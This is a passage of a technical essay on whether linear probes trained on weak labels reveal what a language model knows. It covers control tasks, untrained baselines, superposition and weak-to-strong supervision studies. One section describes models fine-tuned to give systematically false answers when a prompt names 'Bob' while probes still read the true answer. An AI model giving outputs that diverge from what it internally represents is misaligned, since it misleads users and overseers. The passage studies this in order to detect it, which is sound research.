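Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and the weak-label probe reaches 88%. The experimenter flips 20% of the control labels, trains the same probe on the result and scores it against the original control labels. If the control probe also reaches 88%, a gain of that size requires only that the activations represent which answer the question proposes, not whether that answer is correct. If the control probe reaches 60%, the real task is easier to read from the activations than an arbitrary one. Random flips are easier to average out than a supervisor's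 mistakes, so this control probably overstates what memorisation contributes.

A different control tests for shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

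For weak labels, one could group prompts of similar length and shuffle the labels within each group. This preserves how often the supervisor answers "yes" at each length, but breaks every other link between label and text. A weak-label probe that does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels has learned only the effect of length.

Another useful check is whether the strong model is needed at all. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that replaces the activations with weighted counts of short character sequences from the text. If a classifier trained on such counts and the same weak labels also beat the supervisor, the probe's gain over the supervisor would not be evidence about the strong model.

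Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can contain information that helps with a random task. A language model represents which word it is reading, so a probe's success on random tags comes partly from the representation.

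### Probes on untrained networks

A copy of the strong model with random weights has no knowledge to elicit, but a probe on it often scores well above chance because random layers pass on a lot of information about their input.

How much training adds varies a lot. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared linear probes on a trained molecule-designing network and an untrained copy. The probes predicted drug-likeness about equally well (0.586 and 0.581), although only the trained network could design good molecules. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer gap in three language models. Features of the untrained copies scored 0.60 to 0.68 and features of the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance.

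An experimenter could apply this baseline to weak supervision by training a probe on the untrained copy with the same examples and weak labels. In the earlier invented example, the supervisor scores 60% and the weak-label probe 66%. If a probe on the untrained copy reached 63%, half of the six-point gain would not depend on pretraining. Neither Burns and colleagues nor EleutherAI appears to have run this baseline for their probes.

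### Accurate probes on a small part of the activations

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (October 2026) raise a more general objection in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They use a classical result which implies that a linear readout can recover almost any smooth target from enough random features. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for a nearly perfect readout.

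An accurate probe is therefore compatible with two very different networks. In one, the probed factors account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, they are among the many things that a weighted sum could extract from a rich mix of features. Kutluozen and colleagues tell the two apart by predicting in reverse, from the factors $z$ to the activations $h$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}$$

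Here $W$ and $\mu$ are the best linear fit. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the factors explain linearly.

They applied this to DINOv3, a later version of the DINO image models, using drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. A linear readout of the pretrained model recovered the 12 position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88. The same kind of readout from an untrained copy reached 0.33 with the same penalty on the weights and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, so an untrained baseline can look much too weak if the experimenter doesn't tune its penalty separately.

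When the positions were used to predict the activations instead, they explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained activations and 2% in the untrained ones. The maximum possible is below 100% because 12 factors cannot explain more variance than the 12 strongest directions contain. In one of the two drawing styles, that maximum was 61%, and the pretrained model reached about a third of it.

They also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Pretraining had clearly added structure that carried over between styles, but the positions were still a modest part of the representation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a speech model tuned to identify speakers. Probes could decode phonetic features from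 its top layers, but these features accounted for a negligible share of the variance.

This distinction probably matters more with weak labels than with true ones. With enough true labels, a probe can find a direction with very little variance, because no other direction predicts the labels as well. With weak labels, the supervisor's shortcut also predicts the labels, and the penalty biases the probe towards whichever direction varies more. So even if a probe trained on true labels does well, one trained on weak labels may not find the same direction.

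Larger models might not solve this. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the readout's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, but the share of variance explained by the positions fell from 0.257 to 0.169. If language models behaved the same way, scaling up could make answers easier to read with true labels but no easier to find with weak ones. This is speculative because the study covered only image models and didn't use weak labels.

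### Information that the model does not use

Even if pretraining put the information in the activations, the model may not use it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested for this. They used a probe to find the direction that encodes a property, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

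In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran a similar test on small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could partly read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing that information did not reduce accuracy, but blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points. Blocking a random attention link cut it by about one point.

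The model may use the information even if removing a direction doesn't change the output. Removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, as *Refit the Probe* states in its full title. Other directions may carry it too, so the experimenter should fit a new probe after the removal to check. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that nesting information helped to compute the attention pattern, although the model didn't need the directions they removed.

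A probe trained on weak labels can benefit from information in the model's activations whether or not the model uses it. But if the model never uses that information, it's hard to justify saying that the model knows the answer. Unused information might also be harder to exploit through fine-tuning, which has to connect that information to the output.

### Why a probe can fail on something the model knows

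The probe may be reading the wrong token or layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influenced the model's answer, but probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but the tokens no longer influenced the answer. Probes on a separate summary token reached over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. An experimenter who probed only one token at one layer could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on which token and layer they chose.

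The knowledge may also be in a nonlinear form. Mehri and Schütze distinguish "active" facts, which help a model learn something new, from "inert" facts, which it can state but not build on. They found relations that a model recalled well even though a linear probe could not read the answers from its activations. The probe's failure on those relations doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. It may not show that the answers were stored nonlinearly either, because the probe used only the 16 directions with the most variance, and the answers could have been linearly readable from a direction with less variance.

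*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a more flexible probe may better estimate whether information is present, but it also learns more by itself. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for the grammatical links between words, neural network probes scored 92% to 94% and a simpler probe scored 89%. But the neural network probes scored about as well on the control task, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from ELMo.

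A third possibility is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, five features could be arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, with at most two active at a time. The activation is the sum of the active arrows. Each combination gives a different sum, so the activation determines which features are active.

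A linear probe still can't detect the first feature reliably. Along that feature's direction, the first and third features together give 0.19, while the second feature alone gives 0.31, so any threshold makes mistakes. No other direction works either, because the midpoint between "first and third" and "first and fourth" lies on the line between "none" and "second and fifth", and so no straight line can separate the cases with the first feature from those without it. Recovering the feature therefore requires a nonlinear step, even though the network builds each activation by addition.

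Finally, there may be too few labels, and more are needed when the labels are weak. Random errors in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels shrink the difference between the class averages by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ given earlier, but not the sampling noise, so estimating the direction equally well takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. With 30% of labels wrong, that is 6.25 times as many, so 5,000 weak labels estimate the direction about as well as 800 true ones. If the errors are systematic, even unlimited labels may not be enough.

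### Answers that the output does not give

The strongest evidence that activations can hold answers missing from the output comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 yes/no datasets. The training answers were correct when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and contained a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the Bob answers marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

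Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on Alice prompts, with correct labels, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the model's output followed Bob's errors. The best method fed the probe activations from two versions of each question, one with "true" appended and one with "false", or the equivalent pair of answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in area under the ROC curve between untruthful and truthful contexts.

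In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On average, the best method scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on sentiment and on which hemisphere a city is in. On two datasets, the floor and ceiling were so close that this share meant very little.

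Probe results also depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best layer on prompts like those in training. They fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the share of the gap that the best method recovered on hard questions fell from 76% to 69% in a comparison that excluded the largest model, so heavier training may make the truth harder to recover.

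These probes had much better labels than a weak supervisor would provide. Every training label was correct, and only the name in the prompt and the difficulty changed at test time. A weak supervisor mislabels some training examples, so a probe trained on its labels can learn the wrong direction.

The floor in the same experiment is a closer match to weak supervision, because it comes from a probe trained on Bob's incorrect labels and scored against the truth. That probe scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on correct labels for the same layer and contexts scored 0.86. The activations contained the right answers, but the probe trained on wrong labels barely picked them up. Most weak supervisors should do less damage, because the models had learned during fine-tuning to produce exactly the errors in Bob's labels.

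The experiment shows that a model can give a false answer while a probe can still read the true one from it, and the effect was stronger in more capable base models. Fine-tuning had taught each model to answer correctly for Alice, though, so we can't conclude that pretraining alone supplied the answers.

### Knowledge that comes from the supervisor

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues looked for information that the labels supplied. They paired each of four supervisors (about 1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three strong models (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, for 180 training runs. They split 10,000 training examples randomly in half. The supervisor learned from true labels on one half and then labelled the other. They fine-tuned the strong model on the supervisor's labels, using LoRA and the confidence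 loss.

The comparison model is another copy of the strong model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's half of the data with the same true labels the supervisor received. If the supervisor gets a test question right and the comparison model gets it wrong, the difference should come from the supervisor's pretraining. If the student also gets that question right, it may have picked up the knowledge through the supervisor's labels.

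| Supervisor | Strong model trained on true labels | Approximate share of test questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | about 12% |

The shares follow from the average accuracies that Goel and colleagues report. The supervisor averaged 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the comparison model 86.3%. On average, 89.2% of questions were answered correctly by the supervisor, the comparison model or both.

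Some of the student's correct answers must be luck. When Goel and colleagues retrained models on the other random half of the data, still with true labels, 10% to 11% of predictions flipped. That could explain nearly all of the 12% accuracy on questions both models got wrong. The 42.2% is much higher, so they conclude that knowledge passed from supervisor to student.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 10% flip rate is probably too low a baseline. Predictions flip most often on questions where a model is unsure, and two models are more likely to disagree on those questions. A better baseline would be how often a strong model retrained on the other half of the true labels answers these questions correctly.

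The contribution is also small in absolute terms. The questions involved are about 3% of the total, and the student got 42.2% of them right. That adds about 1.2 points to its accuracy, compared with about 7 points from the questions that only the comparison model got right. Copying the supervisor's correct answers can raise the student above its own starting point but not above the supervisor, because any gain over the supervisor has to come from questions the supervisor got wrong.

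Goel and colleagues attribute the student's success on those questions to elicitation. Elicitation probably explains much of it, but their design doesn't rule out learning from the labels. Oh and colleagues showed, using a student without pretraining, that the labels can carry a general pattern even where individual labels are wrong.

On its own training examples, by contrast, the student was right on 59% of the questions that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the comparison model got right. It had fitted the supervisor's answers in training, but on new questions it behaved more like a strong model trained on true labels.

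Goel and colleagues put the student's starting point at 75.1%, which they measured by training a classifier head on the strong model. That is 4.1 points below the supervisor on average, while fine-tuning on weak labels ended 3.3 points above it. If the rest of the model was frozen, the head was a linear probe, but they don't state which labels they trained it on. If they used weak labels, this would be another case where a probe does worse than the supervisor and fine-tuning does better. If they used true labels, a linear readout of these models would have failed to match the supervisor even with perfect supervision.

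The sample may make weak supervision look more effective than it is, because Goel and colleagues dropped three other supervisors after finding that training on their labels made the student less accurate on some tasks.

### Two readings of the fine-tuning gap

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks, because none of the modifications it tried consistently improved on that training. On the other reading, the gap between probes and fine-tuning shows that training on weak labels changes the model's features.

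Both could be true, because fine-tuning might change the features to express knowledge already in the pretrained model. They conflict only if the change adds new knowledge, in which case the student's accuracy would overstate how much the pretrained model contained.

The evidence that elicitation is nearly complete is fairly weak. A few attempts to improve it failed, but others may work. Students also often remain less accurate than the model trained on true labels. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, which used EleutherAI's code and models of similar size, the student missed 28% of the questions that the true-label model got right and the weak supervisor got wrong. If elicitation was complete, either the true labels taught the answers to most of these missed questions or the difference is random variation between training runs. With an overall flip rate of 10% to 11%, random variation could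 plausibly explain some of them.

Burns and colleagues' 78% result is harder to reconcile with complete elicitation, at least for GPT-4-family models, because a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations was more accurate than the model's own answers. But the probe was trained on true labels, and without a control task or an untrained-network baseline, some of its advantage could come from what it learned from those labels.
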